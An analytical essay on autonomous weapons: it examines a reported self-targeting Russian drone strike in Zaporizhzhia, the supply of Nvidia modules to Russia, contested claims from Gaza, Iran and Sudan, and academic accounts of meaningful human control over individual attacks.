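The strongest description of the drone is in Semafor's headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. In 2025 she had said that "killer robots" were not yet deployed in Ukraine. In Rzeczpospolita's account, her view of the strike depends on the findings about it holding up. Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* reports that, in her analysis of Russian systems, she says the technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation.

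Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone as a pre-programmed tool that its makers had trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. Serhiy Minaiev, the colonel who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, said that "machines are making decisions to strike". These statements are compatible, because Kushnikov was talking about how the drone was prepared and Minaiev about targeting in the last moments of its flight.

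If the software picked a tank and nobody could stop it, the attack was fully autonomous in the sense used here. The best argument against the label is that the station was the real target and the tank was only the aim point. When a pilot marks a building and the guidance system decides which part of the wall to hit, people would still say the pilot chose the target. A station with two or three tanks may also count as a "specific group of targets" that humans have determined, which would put the drone, in this use, outside the CCW's working definition.

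The answer depends on the area the software was set to search, which no one has published. If the drone could attack only inside the station, humans had made most of the choice of target. If it would have attacked any propane tank it saw after a certain point on its route, it could have hit one at a restaurant or in someone's garden, and humans had chosen only a type of object and a part of the city.

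What the drone is called matters less to the danger on the ground. People endangered bystanders when they decided to send an explosive drone at low altitude to a petrol station in a city, and a better object detector wouldn't have steered it around the apartment building. That decision also raises the question of whether the strike was lawful.

### Later findings

Ukraine first shot down an autonomous Molniya a few days after the strike. Euromaidan Press reported on 9 July that Ukraine had used interceptor drones to do this over Zaporizhzhia because there was no signal to jam. Early Ukrainian assessments named the 50th Varyag brigade as the main operator, alongside Rubicon, another unit that tests new Russian drones.

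Beskrestnov found a separate explosive circuit in the drone that goes off when someone opens the top cover. The drone's makers evidently wanted to keep Ukrainians from examining it, so it is odd that they left the modules unencrypted. They may have relied on the explosive, or they may still have been testing the drone and not yet added encryption.

By August the city had put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting. Workers had also propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks, hoping the software would no longer recognise the tanks. It is unknown whether this works, and developers could retrain the software on pictures of the new shapes, as they could with Russia's zebra-striped trucks.

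On 29 October Beskrestnov told Novyny.LIVE, in *Российские дроны с ИИ самостоятельно находят цели* (2026), that dozens of Molniyas with this technology were attacking in the Zaporizhzhia direction every day, and that V2Us, Lancets and some modified Gerans used it too. This goes further than his July remark about the Shaheds, though by "this technology" he meant image-based navigation as well as the search for targets.

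He said a crew can also instruct such a drone, for example, to find a railway line, follow it until it detects a train and attack the locomotive. It can also search for warehouses, which it recognises by their shape and by the trucks parked near them. These tasks leave more to the software than the petrol station did, because the planners don't know which train will be on the line, and it could be a passenger train.

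But these examples describe what he says the drones can do. He reported only one attack of this kind, in which a drone launched from Crimea found and struck Ukrainian port facilities by itself. The article doesn't name the port, give a date or say how he knew the drone had found the target on its own.

He also noticed that Russian social media channels were offering money for videos of Shahed strikes, which he took as an attempt to find out how well the drones' visual navigation works. This is plausible, because the developers of a drone without a radio link can't see whether it recognised the right object or hit a wall. In 2025, Calibre Defence had similarly noted that test flights of the V2U could improve its software only if the Russians recovered the drones or received their data in some other way.

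### How the computers reach Russia

Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson Orin to four types of Russian weapon: the V2U, the MS001, the Molniya and the new S-71M Monochrome cruise missile. The module's presence doesn't show that a weapon chooses its own targets, since it can also run navigation or terminal guidance, and Western drone makers such as Helsing also use Jetson computers. Bondar called the module the "best evidence" that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI, a weaker claim than saying it proves what happened in a particular attack.

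Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the Jetson Orin is a consumer-grade product for students, developers and start-ups. It said the product isn't available in Russia and that many resellers offer used ones. The company said it cannot track products after selling them, but would act if it found a customer breaking US export controls.

According to Tom's Hardware, US controls cover the AI chips in data centres but not small modules like the Jetson Orin, which start at $249. That describes the rules for advanced AI chips, which are mainly about computing power. Separate and much broader restrictions on trade with Russia have covered a great deal of ordinary electronics since 2022. A US company therefore can't simply ship a Jetson Orin to a Russian drone factory, even though a Chinese student can buy one freely.

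The restrictions have stopped open sales, but the modules still end up in Russian weapons. The Insider reported that markings on the one in the S-71M show it was made in March 2025, three years after the main restrictions began. US officials have described China and Hong Kong as major transfer points for restricted technology bound for Russia, and Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60% of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through China.

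The V2U's Nvidia module came inside a finished minicomputer from the Chinese company Leetop, so a Russian buyer may never have dealt with Nvidia or its distributors. Most of the drone's other parts were also Chinese, but it contained a Japanese light sensor and a relay from Ireland. Tighter control of Nvidia's products alone would therefore leave many other supply routes open.

The controls may matter more if Russia tries to convert its ordinary drones. Beskrestnov reported 30 to 50 V2U flights a day in 2025, which would use up at most 1,500 modules a month. A few resellers could probably supply that many without attracting attention. He has also said that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month, which is hard to reconcile with ten launches a day in the Zaporizhzhia direction. But if that figure is even roughly right, putting a Jetson Orin in every Molniya would cost at least $7.5 million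 a month, and orders of that size would be much harder to pass off as purchases by students and start-ups.

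## How far has use spread to other states and to land and sea vehicles?

Outside the war in Ukraine, there is little public evidence that weapons have chosen their own targets in any conflict since 2020, apart from systems such as Phalanx that shoot at incoming missiles. Journalists and researchers have made such claims about Israel, the United States and Sudan, but where an account gives details, a person seems to have chosen or approved the target. Armed vehicles on land and at sea still depend on operators.

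### Israel's drone swarms in Gaza

In May 2021, during an eleven-day war with Hamas, the Israeli army flew groups of small drones over Gaza to find targets such as rocket launch sites. A then-secret company of the Paratroopers Brigade operated them. According to UAS Vision, the unit's commander, known publicly only as Major "Mem", told the Israeli news site Walla that the swarms had flown more than 30 sorties, which "collected precise intelligence and assisted other drones to carry out attacks".

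The drones in a swarm exchange data and divide up the work, so one person can direct the whole group. StrategyPage (2021) describes a swarm of Thor quadcopters, made by the Israeli company Elbit. An operator tells the swarm where to go, where to look and for how long, and the drones take off and land by themselves. The drones then send target data to a separate fire-control system, which ranks the targets and finds an available ground or air weapon to hit each one.

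A person decided to attack before the attack took place. Defense Update says the army wanted company commanders to order and approve attacks themselves, using their own weapons or artillery, naval or air support. Otherwise, requests for fire could take hours to pass up the chain of command, and the target might be gone by then. So software probably helped find and rank the targets while an officer approved the attacks. That makes the system closer to decision support than to a drone that selects its own targets.

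Some accounts gave the drones a more active role. Eshel (2021), in *IDF Debuts Drone Swarms to Seek and Attack Hidden Targets*, wrote that they could "deliver precision attacks" as well as gather intelligence. ForkLog's *Israel deploys the world's first AI-guided drone swarm in real combat* repeats an army statement that their main purpose was to detect, identify and attack Hamas militants. But the article also describes a human issuing commands to the network, so an armed drone would not necessarily have chosen its own target.

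An AI-generated database entry, OECD's *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time* (2021), went much further, calling the swarms "fully autonomous" and stating that they had identified and attacked targets without human intervention after launch, killing numerous militants. The commander's description doesn't support this. The mistake may come from the word "swarm", which describes how drones work together, not who chooses the target. Defense One's *Israel’s Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021) called this the first use of a "true drone swarm" in combat, which could be correct even if no drone selected a target.

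Most of this information comes from the Israeli army or from journalists who spoke to it. It describes how the unit was supposed to work, but outsiders can't use it to check who chose the target in a particular strike.

Accounts of later fighting also mention operators. The Jerusalem Post (2023) reported that Israeli artillery soldiers operated small loitering munitions called Maoz in Gaza during the war that began in October 2023. Ynet's *Israel's elite drone unit emerges as lethal force* credits another unit, Sky Rider, with killing more than 700 Hamas and Hezbollah fighters, and quotes an officer who said its teams work in the field, not in distant control rooms.

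The Israeli company XTEND further reduces the number of people involved. According to Salisbury CND's *Teams Of IDF Drones Work Together In Gaza Combat Missions*, a single operator in Gaza manages three to five of its drones or robots, which may include loitering munitions. Its chief executive, Aviv Shapira, compares each machine to a specialised tool in the operator's toolbox. This suggests that the operator still chooses the targets, though with less attention for each. None of these accounts describes a munition that found its own target.

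### Iran and Sudan

The United States and Israel claim to have carried out 4,000 strikes in four days of their 2026 campaign against Iran, or about 42 an hour. Munro and Hehir (2026), in *Welcome back to The Autonomous Weapons Newsletter!*, note that this total exceeded that of the first six months of the bombing campaign against ISIS, and that the aim was reportedly to reach 1,000 strikes an hour. At that rate, a hundred officers checking targets would have six minutes for each one.

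Software helped planners work at this speed. The United States used it to identify and prioritise targets for airstrikes, according to Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty*. Pentagon investigators later criticised overreliance on one such system, Palantir's Maven, as well as flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Bzdek, in *Should autonomous weapons be allowed to kill?*, writes that a human must still confirm the decision to strike. By that account, people selected the targets, even if they sometimes relied too much on the software's recommendations.

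It is much harder to tell whether any American drone or missile chose its own target in Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (March 2026) noted that senior defence officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Munro and Hehir, who work on military AI at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for rules on these weapons, concede that outsiders cannot fully know how much autonomy a military used unless it tells them.

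Suggested clues that a weapon selected its own target include an unusually large number of strikes, the use of swarms, and the lack of a stable data link or GPS signal. These are weak evidence because planners with fast software can approve thousands of targets, an operator can direct a swarm, and a weapon with no link may be flying to coordinates that someone entered before launch. Even AI assistance can take years to confirm. Munro and Hehir point to an investigation by Airwars and *The Independent* that found the first government confirmation of a civilian death in an AI-assisted attack, in Iraq in 2024.

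The claims about Sudan are even vaguer. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, states that autonomous weapons "deployed in Ukraine, Gaza, and Sudan" cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants in cities. It doesn't identify a weapon or an attack in Sudan, so investigators have nothing to check. Vedomosti's *ООН и Красный Крест призвали срочно разработать правила для автономного оружия* (2026), which relays a Reuters report in Russian, refers more cautiously to AI systems and "partly autonomous" weapons in Sudan, Ukraine, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf. That could mean drones with terminal guidance, whose operators choose the target. Without more detail, Sudan can't count as a case of autonomous attack.

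### Ground robots and naval drones

Ukraine uses ground robots, naval drones and aerial drones to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, and lay and clear mines. It also uses naval drones to attack Russian ships in the Black Sea. According to a caption in Bzdek's article, Ukraine claimed to have sunk another warship with naval drones, but Russia did not confirm this.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, says that land and sea vehicles need a continuous link to a human operator, who navigates, identifies targets and fires. If the link fails, a vehicle may stop working or drift off course. The paper says the same of "every drone", which cannot be literally true, since it also describes Russia's V2U as fully autonomous. Investigators have recovered Russian drones that had no means of contacting an operator, but no comparable evidence has emerged about a boat or a ground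 robot. Unless such evidence appears, it is reasonable to assume that a person chose the targets these vehicles attacked.

A radio antenna two metres above the water has a horizon of only about five kilometres, so an operator much further away needs a tall mast, a relay or a satellite link to control a boat. This gives navies a strong reason to let boats sail themselves, although whether to let them attack by themselves is a separate decision.

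After a helicopter crashed in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, the US Navy used a Corsair, an uncrewed boat, to find and rescue two soldiers. Military officials said they had sent it instead of a ship or another helicopter because people in the area could have come under fire. Bzdek calls this the first publicly known rescue of people by an uncrewed vessel. The boat didn't attack anything, and although Bzdek describes it as autonomous, he doesn't say how much of the trip an operator controlled.

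The Jerusalem Post mentions "autonomous sea vehicles" in the Israeli navy, but this doesn't establish that any of them has chosen a target. A navy may trust a boat to search by itself long before it trusts the boat to attack. Similar cameras and software could help a boat find survivors or targets, but a rescue boat that mistakes a floating barrel for a person loses a few minutes, while an armed boat that mistakes a fishing vessel for a patrol boat may kill the people on board.

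### Weapons that armies are testing or buying

Reports about the spread of autonomous weapons often mix combat use with purchases. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) counts the Bullfrog among autonomous weapons already in the field. The Bullfrog detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a gun at them, but this does not establish whether a person decides when to fire. The US Marine Corps selected the weapon in July 2026, which is not evidence that it has been used in combat.

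Israel's defence ministry has ordered Elbit drones that can operate in "seek and strike swarms", according to Janes. Common Dreams cites a *Financial Times* report from November 2026 that a US company was in talks to supply Israel with up to 1,000 humanoid robots for Gaza's tunnels, possibly for combat. The talks had not yet led to a purchase.

China has shown robotic dogs carrying rifles, AI-powered drone swarms and uncrewed combat vehicles, some of them in military exercises. Transformer reported that the Pentagon has offered a $100 million prize for drone swarms that respond to spoken commands. The Pentagon has also requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for fiscal year 2027, up from an initial budget of $225 million.

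These programmes give some idea of what armies may use next. Vision of Humanity describes a demonstration in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones. Nobody can watch 200 video feeds at once, so to attack many targets quickly with such a swarm, an operator would have to approve them in batches or let the software choose.

### How common are autonomous attacks?

Autonomous Weapons Watch, which tracks these weapons, reported that by August 2026 no weapon in routine operational use acted fully autonomously from radar detection to hitting the target, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg.

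Taken literally, that claim is wrong, because the Phalanx gun has been able to do this since 1980, as Sari notes. Autonomous Weapons Watch must have had a narrower category in mind, perhaps weapons that go out to look for targets instead of defending a ship. Vesti.bg gives neither the report's definition nor its method.

The organisation is probably the database of the same name that the Future of Life Institute promotes. The institute's campaign page *Take Action* describes the database as covering the most concerning autonomous weapons "being developed and sold". The cover of the institute's *A Diplomat’s Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) uses the database's pictures of products such as Elbit's Seagull, an uncrewed boat.

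A product database does not reliably show how crews use the weapons in it. Watts and Bode listed 24 weapons in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* but said they could not know whether armed forces had used the autonomous features. If Autonomous Weapons Watch relied mainly on its database, it could have missed autonomous attacks. But the institute campaigns against these weapons, so it has no obvious reason to play down their use.

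Part of the disagreement may again come from definitions. Vesti.bg calls a drone semi-autonomous if an operator chooses the area or general target and AI handles the final targeting, and it says such drones are already widespread. This definition covers both drones that use terminal guidance to hit a truck the operator has marked and drones that pick the truck themselves. By this definition, even the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia would be semi-autonomous. If Autonomous Weapons Watch used the same definition, its finding is compatible with the Ukrainian investigators' account of that strike.

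Experts who say that armies have crossed the line usually mean that an autonomous attack has happened at least once. Ryan Jenkins called Ukraine's "Terminator" test "the Rubicon moment" in the Los Angeles Times. Stuart Russell was referring to the Zaporizhzhia strike. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, calls such weapons "a battlefield reality". One attack is enough to cross a moral line even if the weapon isn't in routine service, so Jenkins and Autonomous Weapons Watch could both be right.

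Bondar and Mande appear to contradict themselves, writing both that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". By end-to-end autonomy they mean a machine that receives a goal, plans its own route, finds a target and decides how to strike it. A V2U can select the object it hits without doing all of this.

Claims that no autonomous attack has taken place are harder to defend. In November 2026, The Week's *The United Nations aims to curb ‘killer robots’* stated that AI-assisted drones in Ukraine and Gaza had "remained under human control", which conflicts with the evidence from Zaporizhzhia. The Reuters report that Vedomosti relayed said only that there was no known use of fully autonomous systems directly *against people*. The Zaporizhzhia strike doesn't contradict that statement, because the software was apparently looking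 for propane tanks, but the "Terminator" test does if it killed soldiers as described.

No one has published a count of autonomous attacks. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The figure covers AI guidance in general, and the ministry said that a human decides when to use it. Tests that month measured how well drones could complete an attack, not how often they choose the target. The drones had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls.

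As a rough estimate, V2Us and AI-equipped Molniyas might account for about 1.5% of Russian drone flights. This assumes that Russia uses 200,000 drones a month; Bondar and Mande write that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands. The V2U flights that Serhii Beskrestnov reported in 2025 would come to at most 1,500 a month. His later figure of "dozens" of AI-equipped Molniyas a day around Zaporizhzhia might add another 1,500.

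The largest uncertainty on the Ukrainian side is the Hornet, because Ukraine reportedly used more than 10,000 of them in three months. Even if all of them had attacked without human approval, contrary to what Ukrainian officials say, they would make up less than 2% of 200,000 flights a month.

These percentages could be too high, because some of the drones may have flown to fixed coordinates or crashed before selecting a target. They could also be too low as a share of attacks, because many of the other flights are for reconnaissance or supply. The Russian estimate also depends on reports from one Ukrainian observer, who leaves out an unknown number of modified Lancets and Gerans.

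A typical strike by a single small attack drone still involves three to six people, according to Bondar and Mande, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack.

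## What is meaningful human control, and did these weapons have it?

Someone makes a decision whenever a weapon is launched, so a promise of "human control" rules out almost no weapons. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36. The British government had promised parliament that humans would always control its weapons. But in 2011 its defence ministry had published guidance describing a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the guidance, it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire without the supervisor's approval, and this would be legal if the software could properly apply the law of war.

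Article 36 wanted a standard that such a drone would fail, and proposed that people should have meaningful control over each individual attack. It listed three minimum requirements. First, the operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why the software proposed a particular object. Second, a person must start the attack with a deliberate action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result. Article 36 (2015) later put it more simply, saying that control has to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

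As the phrase spread, people often left out "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that the shortened phrase could mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions (selecting and engaging targets) or over each attack. A government could support one of these and reject another. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) called this a "constructive ambiguity" because it kept governments talking when they couldn't agree on what an autonomous weapon was. They also thought someone still had to work out what the phrase requires.

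### What the main accounts require

The most practical account is SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote with the ICRC. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. To compensate, the study proposes that people limit three other things:

- **The weapon.** They restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the effects, and they make sure that someone can deactivate it.
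- **The surroundings.** They use it only where there are no civilians, or keep civilians away while it operates.
- **The attack in progress.** Someone supervises the weapon and can intervene.

How much each limit achieves depends on the target. A limit on target type achieves a lot when the target is a warship or an incoming missile, because these are military by nature and remain so. A bridge is a lawful target only in some circumstances, and these may change after launch. The study concludes that supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable situations. According to UNIDIR (2022), people in the debate widely accepted these three kinds of control as practical limits by 2022. But SIPRI and the ICRC did not specify how many minutes or square kilometres would be too many.

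*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from theories of moral responsibility. Someone on a powerful drug still moves his own arms, but he isn't in control in the sense that matters for moral responsibility, because he would do the same thing however good the reasons against it. The paper's first condition for control over weapons, called tracking, is similar. A weapon must respond to the relevant reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If they would not attack with children present, the weapon must behave differently when children are present.

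They illustrate the condition with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but it had learned to look for the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A drone that recognised army trucks by the muddy tracks they park on would have the same fault, which might go unnoticed if the drone had a high hit rate in trials.

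Their second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon both understands what it can do and realises that others may hold him responsible for it. Suppose the programmers know the weapon's weaknesses but assume that commanders will decide when to use it, while the commanders accept responsibility but think the weapon is better than it is. Then nobody meets the condition, even if they are all acting in good faith.

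The two authors accept that, on this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to carry out an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it if it does what he wants. They consider control necessary but not sufficient for a weapon to be acceptable. They leave open whether the weapon should respond to the reasons of the operator, the designer or the legislator. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, aimed to resolve an ambiguity in such accounts so that designers could apply them more easily.

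The United States prefers the wording of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. SIPRI treats this as one of several ways to express a shared concern, but the wording matters because a commander can exercise judgement before launch and have no control afterwards. "Appropriate" also allows the standard to vary with the situation, which is sensible because a sailor with six seconds to stop a missile can't deliberate like an officer planning a raid. But it also lets the Pentagon decide for itself what is appropriate.

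### Must a person choose each target?

These accounts disagree most clearly about a self-targeting drone whose crew has chosen the area, the time and the class of target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe two opposing views. Roorda, who studied NATO's targeting procedures, argues that these choices can give people enough control, because commanders who follow the procedures will use such a weapon only where it will behave as they intend, and are clearly to blame if they use it elsewhere. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that a person must make a "near-time decision" to initiate each attack.

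Two points support Roorda's view. People often control things from a distance or in advance, and a gunner who shells a trench doesn't choose which soldier he hits. The choice of area can also matter more than anything that happens later. In the earlier example of a drone searching for trucks, choosing the area removed most of the danger to civilian vehicles. An operator who looked at a blurred image for two seconds might not have removed as much.

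Involving a person may even make the result worse. An article in War on the Rocks argues that human control can be an illusion that distracts from other ways to make military AI safe. Its examples are ship defences, which have to react faster than people can, and groups of hundreds of drones that constantly change their behaviour as they share information. Nobody could follow such a group closely enough to approve each step.

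The case for having a person choose each target rests on facts that nobody can know at launch. By the time the drone finds a truck, the driver may have climbed out with his hands up, or an ambulance may have stopped behind it. The truck would still match the target class "truck" in either case. Planners can estimate how likely such events are, but only someone who sees the truck just before the strike can respond to them. The comparison with artillery also fails here, because a gunner knows where his shell will land, but a crew that sends a drone to search ten kilometres of road doesn't know whether it will strike in a field or outside a school.

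Article 36 also argues on principle that people should deliberate, legally and morally, about every individual attack. Its 2013 paper explains why better software would not remove the need for this. The law of war forbids attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians, but no formula defines "excessive", so people have to make a moral judgement. Readers who care only about how many civilians die will not find this convincing if a machine would kill fewer. The argument about unknown facts should persuade them too, as long as an operator could see those facts and act in time.

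The two positions are closer than they sound because of how "attack" can be defined. SIPRI considers an attack to start when someone activates the weapon, because everything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger from then on. By that definition, a soldier who switches ten drones to search mode has initiated an attack and might claim to meet Asaro's requirement. Article 36 partly anticipated this. It accepts that one attack may include several specific objects, but says control is no longer meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need fresh consideration.

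Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't have to be close in time or space, but they doubt that present procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon: its range, accuracy and explosive power, whether it could comply with the law in that place, how much supervision it needed, whether his staff could deactivate it immediately, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well the operators were trained. A general in the middle of a battle may not manage all this, even if the procedures require it.

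Choosing the area, time and class of target in advance is enough for meaningful human control only if no important decisions remain at the moment of attack. A ship's gun that fires at fast objects approaching over empty sea nearly meets this condition. For a drone that searches for trucks for half an hour on a road that civilians use, choosing these limits in advance is not enough unless someone can also watch the drone and stop it.

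### Approval without judgement

Requiring a person to approve each target helps only if that person can tell a good target from a bad one. For *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied in detail how operators worked with the systems involved in several mistaken shootdowns, including those by Patriot and the USS Vincennes. They found that in some situations a human formally made the decision but had no real ability to decide otherwise.

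One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without questioning it, which can develop even in conscientious people. After a system has been right 99 times, its crew come to see checking as a waste of effort, and a wrong answer looks the same on the screen as a right one. Patriot's commanders trusted the system too, and between 1991 and 2003 the US Army became so confident in its automatic mode that it reduced the crews' training and used less experienced people. The officer who made the decision in the Tornado case was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training.

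Supervision is also difficult. Much of the time, operators have too little to do to stay alert. When something goes wrong, they may suddenly have more work than they can handle, in a situation they haven't been following closely. They may not know how the software produces its results. Patriot's air-battle software had more than 3.5 million lines of code, and the army didn't tell crews how unreliable the software's classification of objects could be, because it kept expecting a technical fix.

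An operator can also make a disastrous decision without trusting the machine too much. In January 2020, an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian commanders said the crew had received warnings of incoming cruise missiles, had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, and had tried but failed to reach their superiors for authorisation. Bode and Watts think a person probably misidentified the airliner, since it flew so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have classified it as one.

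Bode and Watts chose incidents that ended in disaster. When a crew correctly overrules the computer, there is no wreckage to investigate, so these cases can't show how often operators prevented a disaster. They show that human approval can be worthless, but not how often it is.

Israel's Lavender software raises the same problem, although it only recommended targets by marking people as suspected militants. Most warnings about AI in war had focused on "Terminator-style" weapons, according to Fortune (2024). The journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in April 2024 in the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call. According to Common Dreams, he had spoken to six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in Gaza.

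According to a summary in Longreads (2024), the army allowed officers early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One source, who said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp", reported normally spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. The 20-second figure comes from one person's description of their own practice, though newspapers often repeat it as if it applied to the whole army.

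+972 also reported that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). If so, a list of 1,000 names would include about 100 people wrongly marked. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve the whole list in about five and a half hours. Checking that each target is male would catch a woman on the list, but not a man the software had mistaken for someone else. More time would have helped only if officers had used it to look at other evidence.

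The Israeli military disputes this account. The Conversation quotes the military as saying that "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target is lawful. Outlook India reports the military's position that analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and operational commanders decide whether to strike. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible. In both, software sorts first and a human then reviews the result, so the question is how careful that review is.

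The army describes a duty to check, while Abraham's sources say there was no requirement to check thoroughly, so the two accounts can't both be completely right. The duty may have existed only on paper, or the army may have introduced it later. An internal order from October 2023 or a record of how many names officers rejected would help settle the matter. The Conversation also mentions an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence official said it was "not feasible at all" for a human to review every AI-generated target in Gaza.

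Unlike a Phalanx crew, Lavender's reviewers did not have a missile coming at them. If they spent 20 seconds on each target, it was because the army wanted more targets or had too few people to review them, and the army could have changed either.

According to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, loitering munitions that can recognise targets usually still operate with human approval. A drone operator who supervises several of them at once could face the same pressure as a Lavender reviewer.

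### Patriot, the "Terminator" test and Zaporizhzhia

The accounts of control lead to different conclusions about the Patriot crew's shooting down of the Tornado, the Ukrainian "Terminator" test and the Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia. The table assumes that Kokhanovskyy described the test correctly and that the Ukrainian investigators were right about the Russian drone's software.

| | Patriot and the Tornado | "Terminator" test | Zaporizhzhia |
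|---|---|---|---|
| Did a person choose the particular object? | Yes, from the computer's suggestion | No | No, but people chose the petrol station |
| What limits did people set? | A very broad target profile | A set area; target types unknown | Certain types of object; search area unknown |
| Who else was at risk? | Friendly aircrews | Unknown | People in a city |
| Could anyone intervene? | Yes | No | No |
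| Did the weapon respond to its users' reasons? | No, it reported a friendly aircraft as a missile | Probably, if it hit soldiers and a truck | Possibly, until it hit the wall |
| Did someone understand the weapon and accept responsibility? | Doubtful | Unknown | Unknown |

Formally, the Patriot crew had the most control, because a person decided to fire at that object and could have held fire. Their control still fails Article 36's test because they lacked adequate information, and it fails the philosophers' tracking condition because the system did not distinguish a threat from a friend. Engineers and testers knew about some of the system's weaknesses, but the lieutenant probably didn't, so it is doubtful that any one person met the tracing condition.

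In the F/A-18 case, the battalion officer gave an order that caused a launch. That looks like the deliberate action that Article 36 requires, but by Hawley's account he didn't intend to fire at anything.

Of the three attacks, the "Terminator" test most clearly fails the requirement that a person choose each target. But it might meet Roorda's standard if the area was an enemy position with no civilians. It could also meet the tracking and tracing conditions, since the crew apparently wanted to destroy whatever was there and the people running a ten-drone trial probably understood the equipment. Under SIPRI's approach, a small, static area without civilians might make up for the lack of supervision, but nobody has published enough about the place to judge.

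The approaches disagree most about the Zaporizhzhia strike. The strike would do badly on SIPRI's three kinds of control, because the Russians sent a drone that nobody could stop into a city full of people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition is easier to meet. If the planners wanted to blow up the petrol station and didn't care who was nearby, a drone that targeted the propane tanks was responding to their reasons. They would have had a good deal of control over the attack, at least until the drone hit the apartment building, and would also be more clearly to blame. If they had wanted to avoid civilians, the drone would fail the condition, because there is no evidence that it could take bystanders into account.

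Article 36's standard requires people to choose the target. Whether they did depends on whether the target was the station or a tank. Either way, the planners couldn't know who would be sheltering by the wall, so they probably lacked the information the standard requires.

The "Terminator" drones therefore seem to have left the most to software, while the Zaporizhzhia drone exposed the most civilians to its mistakes. Neither was under meaningful human control if that means a person made an informed decision about the particular object. The Patriot crew decided on a particular object, but with poor information. The American phrase doesn't help rank the three, since people can disagree about what was appropriate in each case.

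### Is the standard too vague to use?

If experts can disagree about whether anyone controlled a particular strike, governments may agree to "meaningful human control" without changing what they do. There is a precedent in US law, which since 1987 has barred systems such as Patriot from using lethal force against ballistic missiles without "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Nobody ever defined that decision, according to *Meaning-less Human Control*, and Hawley thought the law had hardly affected how the army designed or used the systems. He wrote that the army could meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

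Vagueness alone is not a good reason to abandon the standard. The law of war already forbids "excessive" harm to civilians and requires "feasible" precautions, and armies train officers to apply both. The problem with the 1987 law was that nobody said what a human decision had to include. Researchers have since become more specific. Bode and Watts say an operator must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to scrutinise the system's choice and abort the attack.

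An army can test most of this. It can ask operators to predict how the system will classify unusual objects and measure whether an abort command arrives in time when the enemy is jamming. In 2023, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues similarly turned tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can design for. One is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. By that standard, the 22-year-old lieutenant should not carry most of the blame for the loss of the Tornado.

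Rejection rates can reveal a failing approval step even if nobody knows which approvals were wrong. If a system marks the wrong target 10% of the time and its operators reject 2% of its proposals, they catch only a fifth of the errors even if every rejection is correct. In general, the share of errors that operators catch is at most *r*/*e*, where *r* is the rejection rate and *e* is the error rate. This method requires a separate estimate of the error rate, for instance from careful checks of a random sample.

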